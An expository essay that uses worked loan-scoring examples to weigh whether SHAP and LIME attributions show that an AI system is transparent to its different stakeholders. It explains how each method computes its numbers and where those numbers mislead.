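# Whether SHAP and LIME explanations are evidence that an AI system is transparent to its stakeholders

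## What transparency asks for, and who asks

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. Each takes a single prediction, such as a credit score or a diagnosis, and gives every input to the model a number for its part in the result. A list of these numbers is called a feature attribution, or attribution. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, defines SHAP as a method that assigns each input its average added contribution across all possible subsets of the inputs, and LIME as a method that fits a simple model to the area around the case of interest.

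Developers use SHAP and LIME explanations to debug models. Organisations also show them to customers, doctors, auditors and regulators as proof that a system is transparent. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that insurers might deploy complex AI systems only alongside tools such as LIME or Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP). The association reasons that such tools enhance transparency and trust, but it wants insurers to recognise their limitations.

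Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, describes a loan applicant, Alice, who gives a bank all the information it asks for and is refused without a reason. Alice cannot tell how to improve her chances, and if the bank's system is biased, nobody is likely to find out. Chen proposes telling her which factors contributed most to the decision.

Suppose the bank does so with a SHAP chart (the figures are invented). The average applicant scores 0.70, the cut-off is 0.50, and Alice scored 0.41. The chart has four bars: account balance, −0.20; income, −0.08; age, −0.04; time in current job, +0.03. They add up to −0.29, which equals the gap between Alice's score and the average.

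The chart shows how one method divided that gap among four inputs. It doesn't show whether the bank had Alice's balance right, whether a larger balance would have got her the loan, whether a man with the same figures got one, or whether anybody at the bank looked at her file. She might reasonably want to know any of these things.

### Transparent to whom, and for what

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, argue that transparency is a relation, though it is commonly described as a property that a system has or lacks. On their account, a system is transparent to a stakeholder to the degree that the stakeholder's legitimate questions have answers in the system's structure. They demonstrate the idea on an assessment of an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. A candidate asks why she was rejected, a recruiter asks how the tool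 produced its scores, and an auditor asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others.

A stakeholder here is anyone with a claim to information about the system. A system is transparent to a stakeholder when that person has the true and usable information that their role requires. The statement "the model is transparent" is therefore incomplete without a stakeholder and a purpose.

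Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and a SHAP chart could plausibly satisfy that even if no customer read it. Under the OECD's principles, the people affected should be able to understand how the system reached its outcome, which is a much harder standard to meet.

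If a bank decides which questions count as legitimate, it can always pick one that its chart answers. Brännström and colleagues avoid this by deriving the questions from each role's rights, obligations and practical responsibilities. They quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that other rights often determine what transparency must contain: a person with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and a person with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors. Alice's chart does little to help her find errors. If the bank recorded her balance wrongly, SHAP would show the contribution of the wrong figure without indicating that it was wrong.

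### What each stakeholder needs to know

Developers need to know where the model fails and why. That means knowing which inputs it relies on, whether it has learned a shortcut that will fail in use, and what to change. This is the most technical of the stakeholders' needs, and attributions suit it fairly well because developers can test a suspicious attribution by running the model again.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, here the bank. Chen's list for deployers includes details of the data and the model, its risks and limitations, and the policy for its use. The deployer's staff also need to decide whether to go along with a particular output. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a clinician who has a biopsy result that the model never received. That clinician already has reasons to doubt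 the prediction, and may get more from seeing how a different patient would have fared than from a ranking of the inputs the model used.

Alice is the decision subject, the person the system helps the bank make a decision about. She needs to be told in plain language that the bank used an AI system, what the main reasons for the decision were, whether the facts behind it were right, how to challenge it, and what she could do differently next time. She has no access to the model and usually no way to check what the bank tells her.

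An auditor examines the system on someone else's behalf, and needs explanation less than access to the data, the records of past decisions, and the means to run their own tests. One chart about one applicant does little to show whether the bank treats applicants alike. Yet according to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), audits meant to satisfy European data protection law typically measure the chosen model's accuracy and report its SHAP values, without checking whether another accurate model would have led to a different explanation of the same decision.

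The regulator has to judge whether the system meets the rules, often before anyone has used it. Chen's list for regulators covers the lawful use of data, the model's fairness, safety and security, and its known risks. In public services, the relevant facts may lie outside the model. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) gives as examples an authority's purpose in commissioning an algorithm, the contract terms on data ownership, and the plans for checking the system later.

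McDermid and colleagues set out these differences in a table that matches stakeholders to explanation methods. It lists a version of SHAP as a candidate for explaining a single prediction to the person it affects, and for investigating an accident. For a regulator deciding whether to approve a system, the entry for explanations of single predictions reads "not applicable". The regulator needs an account of the whole model. They offer the table as an illustration, based on their experience of working with developers, industry and regulators rather than on a study of what these people can use. Even so, it is some evidence that one chart could not serve everybody.

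Even readers who want the same prediction explained want different things from the explanation. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) contrasts clinicians, who typically want to inspect the contributions in technical detail, with patients, who need an accessible account that does not alarm them, and data scientists, who study how the attributions behave.

### What would count as evidence

The most widely accepted probabilistic account, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence*, is that an observation E is evidence for a claim H if E makes H more probable: P(H|E) > P(H). Provided H is neither certain nor impossible to begin with, this comes to the same thing as saying that E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* reaches this second form by comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. It is the handier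 of the two, because it also gives the strength of the evidence:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The Encyclopedia uses a medical example to show why it matters. A test comes out positive for 95% of patients who have a disease and for 1% of those who do not. The ratio is 95, so a positive result is strong evidence of disease. If the test also came out positive for 95% of healthy patients, the ratio would be 1 and a positive result would be no evidence of disease, even though the test would still catch as many sick people.

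A ratio slightly above 1 gives little support either. The philosopher Peter Achinstein objects to counting every ratio above 1 as evidence. He points out that an Olympic swimmer doing training laps is slightly more likely to drown than one who stays on land, yet nobody would call the laps evidence of a drowning. There are various answers to his objection, but the practical lesson is to ask how strongly an observation supports a claim, not just whether it does.

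In Alice's case, the claim is that the bank's system is transparent to her, and the observation is that the bank sent a SHAP chart. McDermid and colleagues note that the general-purpose version of SHAP works on any machine learning model. A bank with an erratic model can therefore produce a chart as easily as a bank with a sensible one. A bank with something to hide may be less inclined to send anything, which would raise the ratio a little. But the chart's existence is still almost as uninformative as the medical test that comes out positive for everyone.

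Depending on the claim, the contents of an attribution chart may be better evidence than its existence. Cickovic and Serafino recall the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. A chart for such a model would have no bar for gender whether or not the model disadvantaged women, so the missing bar is not evidence either way.

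McDermid and colleagues report a more favourable case. They trained two neural networks to predict whether a patient in intensive care was ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. Using an attribution method called DeepLIFT, they found that age, gender and ethnicity had importance near zero in one network, while age and gender had more in the other. They warn that it would be too simple to conclude that the first network is less biased, since blinding a model to such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. But they think the difference helps a regulator to ask the right questions. They seem to be right, and that makes the method useful, though the result falls well short of proving that either network is fair.

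### Four claims in one

Part of the difficulty is that "the system is transparent", said on the strength of an attribution, bundles together four claims:

1. The description is true of the model.
2. The description is repeatable: it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.
3. Its audience understands it.
4. Its audience can act on it.

Researchers call the property in the first claim faithfulness and the property in the second stability. They could test both without Alice, because these properties concern only the chart and the model, whereas understanding and action concern the chart and Alice. *Explanation for Whom?* argues that a developer and a regulator can read the same attribution plot carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything, because faithfulness and stability do little to answer the question each of them has.

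Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the others are false. A repeatable description may be false, because a computer that repeats a faulty calculation with the same settings will return the same wrong number every time. A correct description can still mislead the person who reads it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows a plot for a heart disease model in which the SHAP values for age rise as patients get older. A doctor would naturally conclude that a particular patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. For the patient in the paper's example it would be lower, even though the SHAP values are computed correctly.

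An explanation can be true when it is given, and understood by the person who receives it, but still be unsafe to act on. Günther and colleagues also imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in the bank, who learns that a balance of $14,000 would have won approval. She plans to save the difference over two years. By then she will be 34, and with a complicated model the change in age may be enough for her to be refused even with $14,000.

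Whether someone can act on an explanation also depends on their role. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) asks researchers to specify who can act on their findings, which actions the findings enable and where those actions plausibly apply. Alice cannot act on the bar for age in her chart, because she cannot change her age. The bank's developer could respond to the same bar by removing age from the model or investigating why it matters.

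Brännström and colleagues put the truth of an answer before its presentation, and deliberately leave aside whether the recipient understands it. They reason that good teaching cannot fix an answer that the system does not support. They are right to put truth first, since Alice could perfectly understand a false explanation and spend two years saving for nothing. But a true explanation would not by itself make the system transparent to her, so a bank that has shown its chart to be faithful still has to support the other claims.

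### Two distinctions

The work needed to establish the four claims depends on the kind of model. SHAP and LIME give post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training, so they may not match the model. A directly readable model is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation itself. If the bank had used a short scorecard that gave points for income and savings, Alice could have added up her own total, and there would be little question of whether the description fit the model, though she might still dispute the points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly distinguishes interpretability, the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, from attribution, the narrow task of dividing one prediction among the inputs.

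The second distinction is between explaining one prediction, as in that task, and describing a whole system. Specialists call an explanation of one case local and an account of the model's general behaviour global. Even a global account covers only the model, while the whole system also includes the data the bank collected, the cut-off it chose, and the staff who may overrule the score. Brännström and colleagues observe that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a process involving criteria, competition and human decisions, and that an algorithm is only one part of it.

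### Four views

There are roughly four views on what attributions are worth. The first, which the insurance supervisors' guidance comes close to, is that attributions are good evidence of transparency as long as the people using them know their limits. The second is that where decisions have serious consequences, organisations should use directly readable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. The third, held by Günther and colleagues, is that an attribution can support certain narrow claims about a model's behaviour if whoever supplies it checks those claims and spells them out. The fourth, which McDermid and colleagues partly share, is that explaining a model, even with perfect attributions, does not make its use accountable, because accountability requires an organisation to justify its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

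## How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

Judging between these views requires knowing what the numbers in a chart like Alice's measure. LIME and most versions of SHAP change some of the model's inputs, run it again and record how the output changes, without examining its internal workings. They differ in which changes they make and how they reduce the results to one number per input.

A tiny invented model is enough to follow both methods. It scores loan applicants on two yes-or-no inputs, I for high income and L for low debt, each of which is 1 or 0:

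score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1L + 0.3IL

The last term is an interaction. It adds 0.3 only for an applicant who has both a high income and low debt. The model can produce just four scores:

| | Low debt (L = 1) | High debt (L = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| High income (I = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Low income (I = 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Ben has a low income and low debt. He scores 0.3, and a bank with a cut-off of 0.50 refuses him.

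### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. The method runs as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that are either present or absent. In a text the parts might be words, and in a photograph they might be patches of similar pixels.
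2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Loss(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where Loss = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

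Here f is the model under explanation, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of parts present in that copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The loss is large when g gets the nearby copies wrong. The term Ω penalises complexity; for text, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to set a maximum number of words per explanation. They report that with 5,000 copies, LIME could explain a prediction from a random forest (a model that combines decision trees, here 1,000 of them) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took around ten minutes.

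Ben's case has only four possible versions, so LIME can cover them all. If we give Ben's own version a weight of 1, the two versions that differ in one input a weight of 1/2, and the version that differs in both a weight of 1/4, the regression gives −0.5 for having a low income and +0.2 for having low debt.

The −0.5 is a weighted average. Among applicants with low debt, a low income reduces the score by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. Among applicants with high debt, it reduces the score by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. The 0.6 counts double because Ben also has low debt, so the average reduction is (2 × 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5.

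The fitted model puts Ben's score at 0.33, but the real score is 0.30. Because of the interaction, no linear model can match all four scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. A bank that sends Ben a LIME chart could easily include this measure, though he would need some help to read it.

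The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Switching patches of the picture on and off can't reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### The width of the neighbourhood

LIME's weights usually come from the formula π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Only near-identical copies count when σ is small, whereas all copies count about equally when it is very large.

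The width chosen for the neighbourhood changes Ben's explanation, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. In an extremely narrow neighbourhood, low income gets −0.6 and low debt +0.1, which are the effects of changing one thing about Ben and leaving the other alone. In an extremely wide one, low income gets −0.45 and low debt +0.25, because applicants quite unlike Ben now count as much as those who resemble him.

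A narrow neighbourhood is hard to use with real data, even though it seems best suited to explaining one person's case. When a model has dozens of inputs, hardly any random copies fall close to the original, so the coefficients depend on luck. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses what the standard LIME software computes for tables of numbers, the kind of data a bank holds. It proves that as the neighbourhood's width shrinks towards zero, every coefficient does too. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend large widths, and consider the software's default, which grows with the square root of the number of inputs, satisfactory.

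LIME's definition of "local" is broad, however. The software divides each input into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the reference data. To make a copy, it picks a range at random for every input and draws a value from inside it. Closeness depends only on how many of the copy's inputs fall in the same range as the original's. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a copy that matches the applicant in none of the ranges about half the weight of one that matches in all of them.

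LIME gives two applicants the same explanation, apart from random noise, when they fall in the same range on every input, even if the model scores them differently. For example, if $2,000 to $5,000 is one range for account balance, LIME doesn't distinguish a balance of $2,100 from one of $4,900.

Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that LIME meets some minimum requirements. When the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and LIME ignores inputs that the model doesn't use. Their results at intermediate widths are more worrying. In a model of wine data, they found a coefficient that changed sign as the width varied, so the same input could appear to raise the prediction at one setting and lower it at another.

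### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its central idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how team members should divide their joint earnings when some of them are worth more together than apart. In SHAP, the team members are the model's inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction and the model's output for a baseline.

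The calculation starts with a baseline applicant whose high income and high debt give a score of 0.5. It then replaces this applicant's inputs with Ben's, one at a time, and assigns each input the resulting change in score.

- Income first: the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so income gets −0.3. Changing the debt then raises it to 0.3, so debt gets +0.1.
- Debt first: the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so debt gets +0.4. Changing the income then drops it to 0.3, so income gets −0.6.

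The credit depends on the order, and there's no reason to prefer either. Shapley's solution is to average over all the orders, which gives income −0.45 and debt +0.25. (LIME's widest neighbourhood gave the same figures. With more than two inputs, the methods generally part ways.)

For any number of inputs d, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

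The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S take the applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S, and the first is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley chose this rule because it's the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

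- Completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always add the same amount get the same attribution.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* sketches why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Consider a game that pays out only if every member of a certain group takes part. The dummy axiom gives players outside the group nothing, and symmetry and completeness require the members to split the payment equally. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this, so additivity determines the payments in every other game. The loan formula is already written as such a sum. For an applicant with a high income and low debt, compared with one who has neither, the 0.3I goes to income, the 0.1L goes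 to debt, and the two share the 0.3IL equally. Income therefore gets 0.45 and debt gets 0.25.

Lundberg and Lee restated the axioms as three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that an absent input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall. They proved that among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency, as it did when it put Ben's score at 0.33.

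Consistency rules out some plausible shortcuts. The Saabas method, an earlier method for decision trees, credited each input with the change in expected output along the path through the tree, which amounts to using a single order of the inputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that this method has local accuracy but lacks consistency, so an input's attribution can go down when a developer changes the model to make that input matter more.

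The uniqueness result settles how to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline only after somebody has defined v(S), which includes choosing the baseline and deciding what the model's output is when some inputs are missing. The bars in Alice's chart add up to −0.29 because the method guarantees it, and a terrible model's bars would add up too, so completeness isn't a sign that a particular chart is good. At most, checking the sum catches an arithmetic mistake.

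A Shapley value also doesn't measure how much weight the model gives an input in general. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose Alice's bank used such a model and added 0.01 for every thousand dollars of income. If Alice earned $32,000 and the average applicant earned $40,000, her income bar would be 0.01 × (32 − 40) = −0.08, as in her chart. An applicant who earned exactly $40,000 would have an income bar of zero, though the model gives income the same weight for both applicants.

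### Two correct charts for one applicant

The bank could compare Ben with someone other than the applicant with a high income and high debt. Two other baselines give very different charts:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Ben's score minus baseline | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt (1,1) | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Low income, high debt (0,0) | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

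In the first row, Ben and the baseline applicant both have low debt. Replacing the baseline debt with Ben's changes nothing in either order, so SHAP attributes the whole −0.6 to income. In the second row, both have low incomes, so SHAP attributes the whole +0.1 to debt.

Both answers are correct Shapley values and satisfy every axiom. The first explains why Ben scored lower than an ideal applicant, and the second explains why he scored higher than the weakest one. If the bank sent him the second chart without naming the baseline, he would probably conclude that his income had nothing to do with the refusal. But a high income would have raised his score from 0.3 to 0.9. The bank would have calculated the chart correctly, and an auditor who recomputed it with the same settings would get the same numbers.

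This applies beyond the toy model. The example uses a version of SHAP called Baseline Shapley, for which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proves a uniqueness result. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a study of attributions for financial models, adopts it because it preserves the axioms better than other variants. The proofs hold for any baseline the analyst picks. For a refusal letter, the sensible baseline is probably an applicant whom the bank would only just have accepted, since Ben wants to know why he fell short. But choosing that baseline requires a judgement about what Ben needs, which the axioms don't provide.

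### What happens to an absent input

Many SHAP users average over a set of past cases rather than pick a single baseline applicant. Alice's chart, for example, compared her with the average applicant. These users then have to decide what v(S) should be, because if only Ben's debt is known, the model still needs a value for his income to produce a score.

There are two common ways to fill in the absent inputs. One draws them independently of the known inputs, from the data as a whole. The other draws them conditionally, from cases that share the known values. The difference matters when inputs are related. Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 40 had a high income and low debt, 40 had a low income and high debt, and the other two combinations had 10 each. The average score is 0.52, which leaves a difference of −0.22 to explain.

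Take the step where only Ben's low debt is known. Half of all applicants have a high income, so with independent draws the expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. But of the 50 applicants with low debt, 40 have a high income. With conditional draws the expected score is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If only his low income is known, the figures are 0.25 and 0.22. Averaging over the two orders gives:

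| How the absent input is filled in | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | −0.285 | +0.065 | −0.22 |
| Conditionally | −0.390 | +0.170 | −0.22 |

Low debt gets more than twice as much credit in the second row, partly because low debt is a sign of high income among these applicants. Learning about Ben's debt therefore raises his expected income, but his actual income is lower than expected.

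With conditional draws, even an input that the model ignores can get credit. Suppose a bank's model receives both income and a postcode that tracks income perfectly, but uses only income. Independent draws give the postcode no credit. Conditional draws give it half, because the postcode reveals the income. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether this is a flaw. Some researchers want to detect such indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical to credit an input that the model doesn't use. Both views seem reasonable, for different purposes. A developer debugging the model wants to know which inputs it uses, whereas an investigator looking for discrimination by proxy may find it useful that the postcode gets credit.

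Each option also has a practical drawback. Independent draws can create people who don't exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. A dishonest developer can exploit this by training the model to behave well on exactly these cases. Conditional draws avoid most of these impossible people, but they require estimating how all the inputs are related. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the true relationship is typically unknown, so the explanation depends on a second model.

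Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws, then assumed independence to make the computation easier. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue on causal grounds that independent draws are the right way to drop an input and that the conditional definition was wrong. In their view, later attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured conditional draws for risk management, because independent draws test the model on cases that never occur.

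Researchers haven't settled whether SHAP should use conditional or independent draws. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* treats conditional values as the standard, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published five months later, recommends independent draws as the default for tree models. The terms also vary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls independent draws "interventional", while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls them "random" and keeps "interventional" for draws that follow the causal links between inputs. A statement that a bank "used SHAP" therefore doesn't specify which quantity the bank computed.

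### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula requires v(S) for every possible set of inputs. Alice's four inputs give 16 sets, and 20 inputs would give more than a million. Most of the work on SHAP software has gone into avoiding this computation.

KernelSHAP works for any model. Lundberg and Lee discovered that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty for complexity, runs it over all the sets, and replaces the closeness weights with

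weight = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where k is the number of inputs that keep the applicant's values and C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. For Alice's four inputs, a copy that keeps one or three of her values gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two gets 1/8. Under LIME's weights a copy with three of her values would always count for more than a copy with one. For the copies that keep none or all of her values the formula gives infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the baseline output and the prediction exactly. This is how KernelSHAP guarantees completeness. With many inputs it has to work from a sample of the sets, so its results are estimates with some random error.

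TreeSHAP avoids the sampling but works only for models built from decision trees, which are very common in finance and medicine. A tree sends each case down a series of branches according to its inputs. TreeSHAP tracks how all the sets of inputs divide at each branch, rather than going through them one at a time, and combines the results at the end points. The work grows in proportion to the number of trees times the number of end points per tree times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 end points and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, regardless of the number of inputs.

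Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, applied TreeSHAP to a model that predicted kidney failure from 333 inputs, using records of 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients. They estimated that methods that work on any type of model would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the dataset, and would still have left random error in the results. TreeSHAP has no random error, so it returns the same numbers every time, given the same model and settings.

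One setting controls how TreeSHAP handles absent inputs. It can draw them independently from a background dataset, or it can follow both branches wherever the tree tests an absent input and weight each by the number of training cases that went down it, which roughly imitates conditional draws. In 2019 Lundberg and colleagues described this branch-following method as the default. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the software by then used independent draws whenever the user supplied a background dataset. In the current SHAP documentation, the default is "auto", and independent draws require a background dataset. Two analysts at the same bank could therefore explain the same prediction with the same software and get different charts because only one of them supplied a dataset, and neither would necessarily know that they had made a choice.

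### From loan models to language models

Both methods work best when a model takes a fixed list of inputs, each input has a sensible stand-in value, the output is a single number, and the same inputs always produce the same output. A loan-scoring model meets all four conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes models of tabular data as SHAP's original domain and still its strongest fit, but warns that credit data often contain closely related inputs, such as age, length of employment and account balance.

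Large language models fit the conditions badly. The same survey calls attribution for them "largely an open problem", and it lists preferred methods for other kinds of model but none for these. It appeared in July 2026, but its literature search ended in April 2025, so it may miss some recent progress. Faster computers would ease one of the difficulties it lists, the amount of computation required, but they wouldn't settle what to count as an input or how to handle replies that vary from one run to the next.

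Suppose a bank gives a language model Ben's application letter and asks for a recommendation. Before LIME or SHAP can explain the recommendation, someone has to decide what to treat as the inputs. They could be tokens (the fragments of words that the model processes), whole words, sentences or documents, and each choice leads to a different chart. The theorem behind SHAP doesn't determine which to use, because it holds whatever the parts are. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), for instance, restates it for any number of "simplified features".

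Someone also has to turn the reply into a number. They could use the probability that the reply begins with the word "Refuse", but an attribution for that probability explains only that word, not the reasons in the paragraph that follows. The model may also reply differently to the same letter next time, because such systems usually choose their words partly at random.

Absence is harder to define for text than for a table. If the analyst deletes the sentence about Ben's debts, the letter no longer mentions them, and a lender might well find that omission suspicious. Meaning also depends on combinations of words. In "I have never missed a payment", SHAP gives "never" and "missed" separate scores, even though neither word's separate contribution makes much sense.

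The calculation is still possible, since KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs. But a letter of thirty sentences has over a billion possible sets of sentences, so the analyst would have to sample them, and each query takes far more computation than a query to a tree model. The task is more manageable for a narrower text model that sorts documents into fixed categories. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, applies it to that kind of model, where the output is at least a well-defined number.

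AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software to do so, don't have a fixed set of inputs. An agent handling Ben's application might read his letter, look up his credit file and ask him for a payslip before deciding. What it reads at each step depends on what it found earlier. If the analyst removes a sentence from the letter, the agent may never open the credit file, so the outputs with and without the sentence would be based on different sets of documents. An attribution calculated from the difference between those outputs would credit the sentence with the effects of every later step that changed because it was removed.

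SHAP still works for individual components. If the agent calls an ordinary credit-scoring model, TreeSHAP can explain that score as well as usual. But the chart won't show why the agent requested the score or whether it followed the result. For that, Ben or an auditor would do better with a log of what the agent looked up and what it did next.

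## The case that attributions are evidence of transparency

The most favourable view of attributions comes mainly from people who develop the methods, or who build and check models inside companies. They hold that a bank has gone a long way towards making its system transparent if it can produce a SHAP chart for every decision and its staff know the method's limits. Some go further, including Vadrevu (2026), who in *SHARC* applies SHAP to a model of how much capital a bank needs to survive a crisis and concludes that SHAP makes the model "a fully auditable capital engine".

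The view rests on four arguments. There is only one fair way to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Software can calculate this division exactly for a very common type of model. The result is a record of one decision that other people can check. Without it, an organisation with a complex model could say very little about the reasons for its decisions.

### One fair division, computed exactly

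If Alice's bank told her only its main reason for refusing her, she might suspect that it had picked the reason that suited it best. The uniqueness theorem behind SHAP seems to address this suspicion. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the Shapley values, so the bank can't understate how much age contributed. Lundberg and Lee contrasted this with LIME, whose settings they described as chosen heuristically.

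The mathematics is sound. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version of the theorem that includes symmetry as a condition.

Vadrevu applies the argument to bank supervision by matching the axioms to what auditors want. Completeness means no part of the capital figure goes unexplained. Missingness is supposed to rule out "phantom" contributions from factors that play no part. Consistency is supposed to guarantee that a bigger shock can't contribute less to the capital figure.

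Completeness gives auditors a full breakdown, but consistency doesn't provide the guarantee Vadrevu describes. Consistency compares an input's attribution in two different models, whereas Vadrevu compares two sizes of shock in the same model. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* lists the same-model comparison as a separate property, demand monotonicity, which applies only if the model's output never falls as the input rises.

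SHAP can also give credit to inputs that the model ignores. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but SHAP with conditional draws gave all seven some credit. They conclude that the many versions of SHAP make the uniqueness result "meaningless".

That seems too harsh, since the theorem does stop a bank from adjusting individual bars once it has chosen a version. But if Alice suspects the bank of picking a convenient reason, she can just as well suspect it of picking a convenient baseline.

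A fair division also may not be what people want from an explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. Every input then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the smaller input would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one would raise it by only 1%. An equal split is reasonable if the inputs are partners dividing a profit, since neither could have earned anything alone, but it doesn't help someone decide which input to change. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which adapts the method to account for known causes, likewise argues that the axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models.

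The argument from exact calculation is stronger. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that four of the five types of model most popular with data scientists involved decision trees. They also found that TreeSHAP consistently outperformed other methods on 21 measures they had designed themselves. In 12 simple scenarios, Shapley-based methods assigned credit where people thought it belonged.

Exactness helps an auditor because the bank can't keep rerunning the calculation until it happens to get a chart it prefers. But TreeSHAP's exactness applies to the Shapley value, which may not be what Alice asked about.

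### A record of each decision

Vadrevu argues that supervisors need explanations of individual capital calculations, because a summary of how a model behaves on average doesn't justify any particular figure. SHAP explains each case separately, and an organisation can store each explanation. In an example from the Singaporean bank OCBC, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud detection system that selects the ten inputs with the largest SHAP values for each customer whose case it explains, and passes on each input's name, value, contribution and direction.

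Such a record commits the bank to an account of what its model did. If Alice's bank had stored her chart with the model and the settings, an auditor could repeat the calculation, so the bank would have trouble claiming later that her balance played no part in her score.

One argument is that without attributions, organisations would have little to say about how their models reach decisions. It starts from Lundberg and Lee's remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model can't serve as its own explanation, so it needs a simpler one. Without attributions, the bank could give Alice her score, the cut-off and a list of the inputs, but it couldn't tell her which inputs had lowered her score.

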